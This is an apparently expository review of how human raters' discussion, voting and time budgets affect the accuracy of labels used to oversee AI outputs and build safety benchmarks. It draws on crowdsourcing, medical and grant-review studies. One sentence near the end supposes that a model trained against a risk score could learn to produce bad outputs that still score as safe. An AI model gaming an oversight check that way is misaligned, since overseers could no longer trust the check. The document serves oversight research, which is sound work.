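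The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. This advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups' answers. One group's answer was no better than the average of five initial answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten initial answers.

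Extra rater time doesn't explain the groups' advantage. Four groups of five people, each spending 20 seconds alone and a minute together, use just under 27 minutes of rater time per question. That is enough time for 80 people to give 20-second answers alone. The four groups beat 1,400 such answers, so they would almost certainly beat 80.

Averaging more individuals' answers didn't close the gap because averaging removes only the errors that people make independently. Discussion also reduced the error they shared, since the agreed answers were less biased than the average of the members' initial answers. Answering a second time was not enough by itself. On questions that the groups hadn't discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%.

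Navajas and colleagues also tested whether groups had simply combined their initial numbers by some rule. They simulated seven such rules, including taking the median and giving confident people more weight, and the real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a later laboratory experiment, 100 people described how their groups had reached agreement. Their average rating for sharing arguments and reasoning together was 7.7 out of 10, higher than for any other method. People may flatter themselves in such reports, but the simulations also suggest that the groups did more than combine numbers.

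Within each group, people's estimates converged, while the averages of different groups moved further apart. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging the same number of revised answers from people who had talked with one another. The average of five revised answers, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. A team of 20 raters may therefore do better with four separate discussions than with one large one, though Navajas and colleagues didn't test groups of 20.

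These were quick guesses about numbers that few people knew, and people often misjudge such numbers in the same direction. Raters who have already examined an output carefully may have fewer shared errors for discussion to correct.

Pier and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in expert panels. They recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, and had four panels score the same grant applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more, but different panels agreed less. Nobody knows the correct score for a grant application, so the study can't show whether discussion made the scores more accurate. It does show that agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would agree.

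### Predicting whether research findings will replicate

Judging a research paper resembles AI oversight more than guessing the height of a tower does, because the rater has limited time to assess a document whose claim may be wrong. In the repliCATS project, groups estimate the probability that a published finding will replicate, meaning that a new study finds a statistically significant result in the same direction. The correct answer is the outcome of an actual replication.

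Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. Each person reads the paper being assessed and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate, with reasons. The group then sees and discusses everyone's estimates and reasons. Afterwards each person privately gives a second estimate, and the researchers combine these mathematically, so the group never has to agree on one answer.

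*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the procedure in which 25 people in five groups assessed 25 claims whose replication results already existed. Each claim took about 15 minutes of private work and 15 minutes of discussion. The combined estimate of all 25 people was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%).

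In earlier projects, surveys without discussion gave the right answer on 58 to 86% of claims. Those projects used different claims, so the comparison is weak evidence of what discussion added. With only 25 claims, the procedure's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 94%.

The 84% covers only the estimates people gave after discussion. Wintle and colleagues expected these to be more accurate than the first estimates, but even a clear improvement would not show that discussion caused it, because every group followed the same procedure. A control group whose members spent another 15 minutes alone with the paper might also have improved.

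Some participants may have already known the replication results. The researchers left out ten claims that had received media attention, and facilitators asked people to stay out of a discussion if they thought they knew the outcome. But the replications were public, and most participants were psychologists judging papers in psychology. Fraser and colleagues therefore advise caution about the 84% figure.

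The procedure also takes a lot of rater time. Half an hour from five people is two and a half hours per claim, and reaching 84% took five such groups, or twelve and a half hours. That may be reasonable for deciding which important findings to replicate, but no team could do it for every output of a busy AI system.

### Discussion after an AI debate

A more recent experiment tested discussion in an oversight task and found no benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and chose again. In one condition, groups of two to four then discussed the question with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes and gave a third answer.

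These participants were right 52.0% of the time at the start and 63.0% after reading the debate. After discussing it, they were right 62.2% of the time, a drop of about one person.

One plausible reason is that the raters had nothing new to show each other, since they had all read the same debate and none of them was an expert on the subject. In the logic puzzle, by contrast, a person who saw the solution could demonstrate it. The discussion might have turned out better if the raters had examined different evidence.

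Carro and colleagues also combined people's separate answers after the debate. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time, a majority vote 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Voting therefore added one to four points, a modest gain but a better result than discussion produced. They describe voting as giving the largest gains, but those gains compare votes before and after the debate, so they mostly measure the effect of the debate.

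The researchers ran similar tests with language models as judges, instructing each model to start with a particular belief. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25% of cases when the panel could remain divided and in 54% when it had to agree. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve panels of seven copies of one model. These results are only indirect evidence about people, but they fit the view that discussion needs participants who differ from one another.

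### Preparing for discussion with a chatbot

If discussion works by exchanging reasons, helping people work out their reasons beforehand might improve it. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026). Each group used text chat to discuss one political question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

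After reading a neutral introduction, people spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI. The control group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well participants justified their claims, respected counterarguments and tried to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group, so about 62% of them did better than the typical control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the control group. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members had started on opposite sides.

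This doesn't show that the chatbot would help raters reach correct verdicts, because the questions had no gold label and a polite, well-argued discussion can still reach a wrong verdict. The same language model, Gemma 4, was also both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions, so people who had just talked to it may have picked up ways of writing that it scores highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a human review of 108 messages, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

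The chatbot also changed some people's views before they met their group. In the preparation stage, 30.1% of its users changed their rating on a seven-point agreement scale, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of the control group. By the end of the discussion, the average change was about the same in all three conditions, so the chatbot's users had done more of their rethinking earlier.

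Like any assistant that raters share, such a chatbot could make their verdicts less independent before they talk to one another. A team that wants to try one should therefore collect each rater's judgment twice, once before the rater talks to the chatbot and again before the group discussion.

### Recording independent judgments first

In most of these experiments, people wrote down an answer before they talked or saw what others thought. So when discussion helped, as it did in the logic groups and the small groups at the live event, it came after a private judgment. None of the experiments randomly assigned some groups to skip that step, so they can't show how much it improves accuracy. The reason to include it is what a team can do with the record of private answers.

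A team can use the record of first verdicts to find out whether discussion helps on its own tasks. On a sample with gold labels, the team can count how many wrong verdicts raters corrected and how many right ones they changed to wrong. Discussion raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, as is also true when raters revise an AI assistant's answers. Without the first verdicts, the team would know only the final accuracy.

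Keeping a record of judgments made before discussion also preserves disagreement that discussion tends to erase. Three raters can give identical final scores whether they agreed from the start or only after discussion, but a case where they first disagreed is a better candidate for another check.

A written record may help a hesitant rater who alone is right. In the repliCATS procedure, raters see each other's estimates and reasons, without names, before the discussion starts, so the group learns of a doubt even if the rater who has it would not have spoken up. This addresses the silence that Aramovich and Larson observed and reduces the influence of rank. It is a sensible precaution, but nobody in these studies measured how often it keeps a correct minority from being overruled.

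Writing down a view could also make people cling to it. Li and colleagues' experiment provides slight evidence of this. People who reflected in writing took positions 0.14 standard deviations more extreme than those of the control group. But by the end they had changed their views about as much as everyone else, so they don't seem to have been strongly committed to what they wrote.

The evidence favours letting raters give a second verdict privately after the discussion rather than making the group agree, at least where nobody can prove the answer. It also favours asking anyone who changes a verdict to state the reason. If a rater switches because a colleague found an input that crashes the program, someone can check by running the program on that input. If the only reason is that everyone else seemed confident, the rater's first verdict is probably more useful to count.

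## Annotation protocols that include discussion

An annotation protocol is a set of rules for turning raters' judgments into labels. When it includes discussion, the rules also determine which items raters discuss, who talks to whom, and how the group reaches final labels. Discussing every item would be too expensive for most teams, so raters usually discuss only the items they disagree on.

### A full protocol, step by step

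Suppose a team wants to label 100 records of an AI agent's work as safe or unsafe. The discussion time in this example is close to what one experiment measured, and the other times are guesses.

1. Two raters label every record separately, at five minutes each, for a total of 1,000 minutes. This step fails if one rater can see or guess the other's label.
2. A program compares the labels at almost no cost and finds 20 disagreements. It cannot notice a mistake that both raters made.
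3. Each rater writes a reason for each disputed label. At two minutes per reason, this takes 80 minutes. A rater who clicked carelessly may invent a reason and then defend it.
4. The program matches raters who disagree. If each waits a minute for the other, this costs 40 minutes. In a large pool, a lone dissenter may have to face one opponent after another.
5. The two raters discuss each disputed record for four minutes, which uses 160 minutes of rater time. The more confident rater may win without having better evidence.
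6. Each rater privately gives a second label. At half a minute per label, this takes 20 minutes. Some raters may give in just to finish, especially if the team pays for agreement.
7. Eight records are still in dispute, and a senior judge spends ten minutes on each, or 80 minutes in total. The judge may know no more than the raters did.

The steps after the comparison add 380 minutes, which is 38% of the time the first labels took and 19 minutes per disputed record. If every record has a correct label, exactly one of the two raters is right on each disputed record. Choosing between them at random would leave about ten wrong labels, so even perfect discussion would raise accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

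Reviewing only the items on which raters disagree misses mistakes that both raters made. One remedy is to use a model as a further check. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people labeled 27,819 requests and answers according to whether a system should allow them, warn about them, send them for review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5%. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 items on which the two people agreed but a model's separate assessment differed. This catches some of the errors that both people made, but not those that the model also made.

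Raw agreement can also make raters look more reliable than they are. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labeled 120 episodes of agents' work on three criteria. On one criterion they agreed only 65.0% of the time, so both labeled it again separately, and agreement rose to 74.2%. But each of them answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

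κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa was only 0.306, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. The annotators then met to settle the remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 episodes, and kept the original labels on file. When more than half of the items need discussion, limiting discussion to disputed items saves little work.

### MicroTalk and the single written argument

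Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, built an early protocol of this kind without live conversation. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules for answering were not always obvious. A sentence calling someone the president of Botswana counted as evidence that the person had lived there, but a sentence saying that someone worked in a city did not.

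Each worker first gave an answer, and the program asked some workers for written reasons. If someone had already defended the opposite answer, the program showed the worker that argument and let them switch. The program could save money on easy questions by asking for reasons only after the first disagreement.

In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon right answers as good arguments persuaded to adopt them. Drapeau and colleagues responded by keeping only workers whose justifications scored as complex on a formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text. Arguments from these workers raised individual accuracy from 58% to 78%. At equal cost, the full protocol was right on 84% of questions, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates each worker's reliability.

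The timing of the arguments seems to have mattered. Workers who saw arguments for both answers before choosing were no more likely to be right, much like the judges in Parrish and colleagues' debate experiments. In MicroTalk, people committed to an answer first and then saw a reason against it.

But a worker could not reply to the argument or ask what it meant. The written reason also had to persuade everyone who held the other view, whatever their reasons.

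### Cicero and live discussion

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with MicroTalk, replaced the single argument with a live text chat.

Training mixed instructions with practice questions. Workers then took a quiz, and those who kept failing could not continue. The training also covered how to argue. For the task about where people lived, workers picked the best justification from a list and learned why the others were flawed, for example because they cited no rule or read too much into the sentence. Each rule had a short name that workers could cite in the chat.

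After answering every question alone, workers entered a waiting room. The program paired two workers only if they had given different answers to a question and had never discussed it with each other. This guarantees that the process ends, because eventually no such pairs are left. The two could send as many messages as they liked and change their answers, and either could end the chat if it was unproductive.

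The first test used 23 difficult questions, most of them from MicroTalk, about where people had lived. The researchers split the questions among three groups of workers who discussed them live. A fourth group answered all 23 under MicroTalk's rules.

| | Live discussion | One written argument |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 12 |
| Rise in individual accuracy | 16.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Discussions or arguments per worker | 7.7 | 16.8 |
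| Average time for each | 225 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Payment for each | 50 cents | 5 cents |

Each worker in the discussion groups had seven or eight questions, so 7.7 discussions works out to about one per question, each lasting nearly four minutes. Workers in the other group spent about ten seconds per question on arguments. Live discussion added another ten points or so but took more than 20 times as long per question.

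Chen and colleagues attribute much of this cost to waiting for the partner to reply, and suggest that people could exchange messages without being online at the same time. They did not test whether workers would also have improved if they had spent four more minutes alone with the question and the rules. The result therefore supports combining conversation with extra time, rather than conversation alone.

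The size of the advantage over MicroTalk is also uncertain. MicroTalk's own experiment found a gain of 20 points from written arguments, about three times the gain in the Cicero experiment. The Cicero workers had better training, which may have left them fewer easy mistakes to correct. The Cicero experiment also did not filter workers by how they wrote, although the filter had little effect in the team's pilots.

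Voting without discussion did much worse on this kind of question. Chen and colleagues report that majority votes and reliability-weighted votes level off at about 65% accuracy as more workers are added, because there are some questions that most workers get wrong. In their simulations, combining answers after live discussion was more accurate than any amount of voting or one-shot argument. The test had only 23 questions, so each one changes the measured accuracy by more than four percentage points.

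The second task came from the board game Codenames. Workers saw seven to ten candidate words and had to find the one related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a training example, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues included "corporation" and "speed". All three candidates fit a positive clue, but the answer was "card" because "business" is also close to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed.

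Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, which for 12 workers and seven questions corresponds to an increase from 56 to 83 right answers out of 84. Discussions averaged about two minutes. One-shot arguments would have been impractical, because a worker would have had to argue in advance against up to nine other words.

This near-perfect score is weaker evidence about AI oversight than it seems. The researchers designed each question to have one best answer and checked that testers accepted the arguments against the others. Workers also earned an extra 25 cents if they held the right answer at the end of a discussion. The 84 answers were not independent, since a worker could reuse a good argument from one chat in the next. The researchers did not compare discussion with a vote, which might have done well because wrong answers tend to be spread out when there are many options.

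The chat records help explain the gains. When workers changed their answers on the first task, the researchers attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument and 18% to learning the rules. Better training could perhaps teach the rules more cheaply than discussion. Workers who had taken part in discussions also scored somewhat higher on new questions they answered alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

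Chen and colleagues would reserve live discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they think a team may do better to buy more labels and accept some noise.

### Telling errors from ambiguity

Both protocols assume that each question has a right answer that at least one worker can defend. Many oversight tasks fit this assumption less well. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy up a disk and the agent deletes a folder of old invoices, two raters may disagree about whether this was safe.

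When two raters disagree, one may have overlooked a line in which the user said to keep the invoices. The other can correct that error by pointing to the line. If the record does not include the user's full instructions, the case is ambiguous and both raters are guessing, so the missing text would help them more than a debate. If both have read everything and still disagree about whether an agent should ask before it deletes old files, they are disagreeing about the standard, which the team's guidelines have not settled.

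Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, designed a protocol that does not force workers to agree. Workers labeled short texts, reported their confidence, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether others would agree. If they expected disagreement, they chose reasons from a list that included missing context, a vague definition, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail and personal taste.

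The program then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". One task had objective answers (the same question of where people had lived), and the other involved more interpretation (whether a text was sarcastic). Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended partly on why its members had disagreed and on the amount and quality of their discussion. Discussion could also improve accuracy, as in the earlier experiments.

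The "irresolvable" option removes some of the pressure to give in, but it also lets tired raters end a discussion without settling it. The schedule was demanding, with four stages that began an hour apart and only three minutes to join each one. The researchers paid a bonus for completing all four. They also gave everyone the same amount of work whether or not they disagreed with others, so that workers couldn't avoid discussions by guessing what most people would say.

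### Discussion that writes guidelines

Chen later worked with Amy Zhang on a way to match each difficult case to the remedy it needs. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), raters scored items in a way that measured ambiguity separately from disagreement. For example, if every rater gives a comment's toxicity as a range from 20 to 80 out of 100, the comment is ambiguous. If one rater says 10 to 20 and another says 80 to 90, both are sure but they disagree.

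The protocol adds context to ambiguous items, such as the post that a comment replied to. A newly recruited group rates and discusses items with high disagreement, and their discussion produces guidelines for later raters.

Chen and Zhang tested this on the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs. They report results for the most ambiguous 10% of items and the 10% with the most disagreement.

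| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after adding guidelines | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Some of these falls may have happened anyway, because items with an unusually high score on one measurement tend to score lower on the next. Adding context to every item raised average disagreement by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity, because the extra information gave people more to disagree about. In a simulation, choosing the remedy item by item reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the items that received a remedy, but the improvement across all items was not statistically significant.

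Discussion takes less rater time per item when it produces a guideline that applies to many items. If five people spend 15 minutes agreeing on a rule, the discussion takes 75 minutes of rater time, or a minute and a half per item if the rule is used for 50 items. But a bad rule can lead every later rater to make the same mistake. The study measured whether raters agreed more, not whether they were right, so its results don't distinguish a good rule from a bad one that everybody follows.

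### Specialists who overruled a vote

Adjudication changed many labels in a study of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade its severity from photographs of the eye. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compared a majority vote of ophthalmologists with a consensus that retinal specialists reached through adjudication.

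The vote identified 83.8% of the images that the specialists graded as moderate disease or worse, so relying on it would have given about one in six of these images too mild a label. The reverse mistake was rare, since the vote agreed with the specialists on 98.1% of the milder or healthy images.

The researchers examined 193 images on which the vote and the consensus differed. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved flaws in the image, and 16% involved misclassified hemorrhages. Most of these look like errors rather than ambiguity, and discussion can help with errors because one doctor can point to a faint red dot and the others can look again.

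The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the adjudicators also had more specialized training than the people who voted. The consensus also served as the gold label, so it counted as correct by definition. The new labels were probably better, since many of the changes had visible reasons, but an independent test of the patients' eyes would be stronger evidence.

Specialists cannot always settle a disagreement by pointing to evidence. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues note in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* that agreement is typically low where expert judgments rest partly on subjective criteria. They studied medical recordings that experts label in sequence, where how an expert reads one part can affect how they read others. An AI agent's record has the same structure, so if two raters disagree about what the user authorized at the start, they may go on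 to disagree about ten later actions. Adjudicators should therefore probably settle the earliest dispute first.

### Labels in two safety benchmarks

AI safety benchmarks from 2026 often use adjudication, but in a simpler form than Cicero's. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagSafe, which tests whether language models answer harmful requests. To check the benchmark's automatic judge, three trained experts separately labeled 236 responses as safe or unsafe. AURA-Eval (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks and avoid them. In its human check, three annotators from a pool of six labeled each item for the agent's awareness of the risk, the type of action it took, and whether the action was safe.

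| | DiagSafe | AURA-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 236 | 243 |
| All three raters agreed | 97.9% | 67.9% |
| Two of three agreed | 2.1% | 27.6% |
| All three differed | impossible with two labels | 4.5% |

AURA-Eval's lower agreement may reflect its choice of items and questions rather than worse raters. The researchers deliberately included items on which AI judges had disagreed, and two of the three questions had more than two possible answers. On the question of whether an action was safe, all three raters agreed on 83% of items.

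DiagSafe used the majority label as the gold label. The experts recorded their independent labels before anyone reviewed the disagreements, which is good practice, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the review changed any labels. Any changes can't have mattered much, since only five responses were in dispute. The best automatic judge matched the gold label on 225 responses when it had a detailed rubric for each request, and on 206 with a generic prompt. Even if all five disputed labels were wrong, the judge would still be more accurate with the rubrics.

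In AURA-Eval, reviewers decided the cases that the three annotators had left unresolved, and stored their decisions separately from the original labels. The annotators split three ways on only 11 items, none of them about whether an action was safe. The researchers also dropped eight of the 251 items they had sampled. Four of these had more than one defensible label. In the other four, the user's request was unclear, so the human check also led the researchers to remove those scenarios from the benchmark itself.

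Neither team reports testing whether settling disagreements made the labels more accurate. One test would be to plant items with known answers among the disputed ones, such as records in which a hidden file proves what the agent did. Another would be to give the same disputed items to two separate panels. If the panels often reached different decisions, their labels would deserve little trust, even if the members of each panel firmly agreed with one another. In Pier and colleagues' study, grant reviewers agreed within their panels, but different panels often reached different decisions.

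Such a test would give no information about items on which all the first raters agreed. DiagSafe's experts had the same training and used the same written standards, so they could all have misapplied a standard in the same way. They agreed on 231 of 236 items (97.9%), so any remaining errors in the gold labels are more likely to be among those items than among the five they disputed.

Some teams handle disagreement differently. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, has a third expert decide disputed cases. *LPS-Bench* (2026) checked an automatic judge after excluding the six agent records on which its two annotators disagreed. Excluding them avoids doubtful gold labels, but it also removes cases that are probably hard for the judge, so the judge may look more reliable than it is.

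### When raters differ in values

Raters can read the same text, agree on what happened, and still want different labels. Suppose 60% of people find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive. A panel of five random raters, deciding by majority vote, will call it offensive about 32% of the time. The label depends on who is on the panel, and nobody has made a mistake that discussion could correct. A very large panel would almost always call the joke acceptable, but that label would hide the objections of the other 40%.

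Discussion can hide disagreement among raters, because if the minority gives in, the final labels suggest a consensus that does not exist outside the room. Chen and Zhang point out that methods for removing errors cannot fix a group of raters whose backgrounds are unrepresentative. A developer would want to know if the people who object to a joke mostly belong to the group it mocks, but a single label cannot record that.

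A system must still either tell the joke or not, but someone can make that decision after the labeling. A developer can keep the 60–40 split, choose a rule with the split in mind, and then ask raters whether particular outputs break the rule. That question is closer to a factual one, and discussion can help answer it. DiagSafe's experts worked on a question of this kind, since they applied written standards drawn from public guidelines. Their high agreement means that they interpreted the standards similarly, but it does not measure how many people would endorse those standards.

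Teams also need to avoid mistaking careless labels for differences in values. Before concluding that a disagreement is about values, a team could ask the raters to agree on a list of the relevant facts and then label the item again. If a rater notices a line they had missed and changes their label, the disagreement was about facts. If everyone accepts the list and the labels stay the same, more discussion is unlikely to help.

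Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes splitting one verdict into several to make the source of such disputes easier to find. Raters separately judge whether a model completed its task, followed the policy, created a visible risk and refused appropriately. Two raters who disagree about whether a response is "safe" may agree on everything except what the policy allows. Reynolds treats disagreement as a sign of a possible fault in the item or the protocol, and allows an item to remain unresolved. Only one of the six related benchmarks in Reynolds's comparison does the same. The proposal is at an early stage, with 18 test items whose expected answers Reynolds wrote alone, so nobody yet knows how well raters can keep the judgments separate.

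## How to divide a fixed budget of rater time

Extra time, voting and discussion all draw on the same rater hours. Suppose a team has ten hours of rater time to judge 100 AI answers, each either correct or wrong. That allows six minutes per answer. One rater could spend all six minutes on an answer, or three raters could spend two minutes each and decide by majority vote.

### One long look or three short ones

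Whether to give one rater six minutes or three raters two minutes each depends on how much accuracy a rater loses by stopping after two minutes. Suppose one rater is right 75% of the time after six minutes but only 60% after two. By Condorcet's formula, the majority vote of three two-minute raters is then right 65% of the time, ten points less than the single six-minute rater. If raters are 72% accurate after two minutes, the vote is right 81% of the time, six points more than the single rater. The two plans are equally accurate when two-minute accuracy is about 67%.

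Accuracy on long stories seems to stay flat until a rater has had time to find the passage that decides the answer. In tasks like this, three short looks can all end before that point.

The 81% figure also depends on the three raters making independent mistakes. If voting fell short of its predicted gain by as much as it did in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the vote would be right about 75% of the time, no better than one rater with six minutes.

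The team could run a pilot on answers with gold labels, asking raters for one verdict after two minutes and another after six. But 100 of these judgments would take ten hours, the entire budget, and would still measure two-minute accuracy only to within about nine percentage points. A pilot makes sense if the team will do the same kind of rating for months, but for a single batch of 100 answers, the team has to guess from similar tasks.

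### Asking the same rater again

One rater could make all three short judgments by judging the same answer at three separate times, so the team wouldn't have to find and train two more raters.

The largest test of repeated judgments comes from a Dutch casino chain. In late 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million guesses, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were far too high. Averaging a person's first two guesses gave a smaller error than either guess alone. But averaging even ten guesses from one person gave, on average, a slightly larger error than averaging single guesses from two people.

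The reason is that a person's guesses share that person's bias. Write the error of one guess as μ + u + v, where μ is the error common to everybody, u is the person's own lasting bias, with variance τ², and v is noise that changes from guess to guess, with variance σ². The expected squared errors are

t guesses from one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

one guess from each of T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

Repeating the guess reduces only the noise, while adding people reduces both the noise and the personal bias. Setting the two equal gives the number of people that t guesses from one person are worth:

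T = (τ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²/t).

After removing the effect of learning between guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem found that the variance of personal bias (τ²) was about twice the variance of noise (σ²). At that ratio, averaging two guesses from one person helps as much as averaging single guesses from 1.2 people, and no number of guesses from one person helps more than single guesses from 1.5 people.

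Second guesses were more useful after a delay. Averaging two guesses entered at the same time cut the squared error by 16 to 18%, compared with about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. However, people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. An earlier laboratory replication had found no benefit from delay.

A team that has time for a second judgment should therefore usually get it from a second person. If only one person is qualified, that person could judge the item again some days later without seeing the first verdict. Returning to a long document is more useful if the rater reads pages they skipped the first time, but that gain comes from the extra time rather than from repeating the judgment.

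### More time for the doubtful answers

Both plans so far give every answer six minutes. A third plan gives each answer two minutes from one rater, which uses 200 of the 600 minutes, and then spends 20 more minutes on each of the 20 answers the rater was least sure about.

The result depends on assumptions about those 20 answers. Suppose the first verdicts on them were right half the time, as they would be if the rater was guessing, and that 20 more minutes raises this to 90%. The gain in overall accuracy is the share of answers rechecked times the improvement on them:

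20% × (90% − 50%) = 8 percentage points.

| Plan | If two-minute accuracy is 60% | If two-minute accuracy is 72% |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, six minutes each | 75% | 75% |
| Vote of three, two minutes each | 65% | 81% |
| Two minutes each, 20 more on the 20 most doubtful | 68% | 80% |

The third plan does fairly well in the second column without relying on three raters to make independent mistakes. However, the rater's doubts must be informative. If the 20 answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, the plan would score 66% and 76%. It also doesn't correct confident mistakes, which misleading answers tend to produce.

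Discussion would be hard to fit into this budget. If two raters each spent two minutes on every answer, they would have 200 minutes left for discussion. Raters who are 72% accurate and make independent mistakes would disagree on about 40 of the 100 answers. At 19 minutes per disagreement, as in the example protocol for labeling agent records, the team could settle only ten of the 40.

These percentages count every mistake equally, which doesn't suit every purpose. A team may want to catch individual bad outputs, score a system as a whole, or produce labels for training.

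### Catching single bad outputs

Suppose ten of the 100 answers are wrong, and a wrong answer does serious harm if raters accept it. Raters are 72% accurate after two minutes and 75% after six, on correct and wrong answers alike, and their mistakes are independent. The fourth plan below sends every answer that the first rater rejects to a second rater, who has about 12 minutes for each and is right 85% of the time.

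| Plan | Wrong answers caught, of 10 | Correct answers rejected, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, six minutes | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Three raters, reject if two reject | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| Three raters, reject if any one rejects | 9.8 | 56.4 |
| One rater, then a second look at rejected answers | 6.1 | 3.8 |

The last plan has by far the highest overall accuracy, about 92%, but it catches the fewest wrong answers. The second rater can overturn a correct rejection but never sees a wrong answer that the first rater accepted. Letting any one rater reject an answer catches almost all the wrong answers but also throws out more than half of the good ones.

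To catch more bad outputs without so many false alarms, a team has to recheck some outputs that the first rater would accept, and it needs a way to choose them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on a large trial that used an AI risk score for this purpose in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this routine or to a new one, in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

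In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, most of which count as misses.

| | Two readers for everyone | Readers assigned by AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
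| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a rise of 20% or more.

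The two shares in the last row depend on which cancers doctors know about. Adding the cancers found at screening to those diagnosed later gives about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the ordinary-routine group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest means either that the ordinary routine left more cancers undiscovered than the 73.8% implies, or that some of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and that the least dangerous type of early growth had not increased. This favors the explanation that the ordinary routine left more cancers undiscovered, but doesn't settle the question.

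Besides the move of second readings to high-risk women, there were two other changes. Radiologists saw the risk scores, and on examinations scoring 8 or more the AI marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the image unaided. The marks may account for much of the improvement in detection. To separate the effect of moving the second readings from the effect of the AI's help, researchers would need a third group in which the score decided only how many people read the image.

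The time saved is also uncertain, because the trial counted readings rather than minutes. A reading with scores and marks may take longer than one without. Radiologists met in pairs to settle difficult cases about as often in the AI group as in the other group (2,023 times versus 1,958).

For AI oversight, the trial is good evidence that a team can drop most second reviews without missing more problems, provided its risk score is as good as the trial's. The team would have to keep testing the score, because unlike tumors, which don't change in response to screening, a model trained against the score could learn to produce bad outputs that score as safe.

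### Scoring a system

A team that wants to know how good a system is on average can tolerate wrong verdicts on individual answers, as long as the errors cancel across answers.

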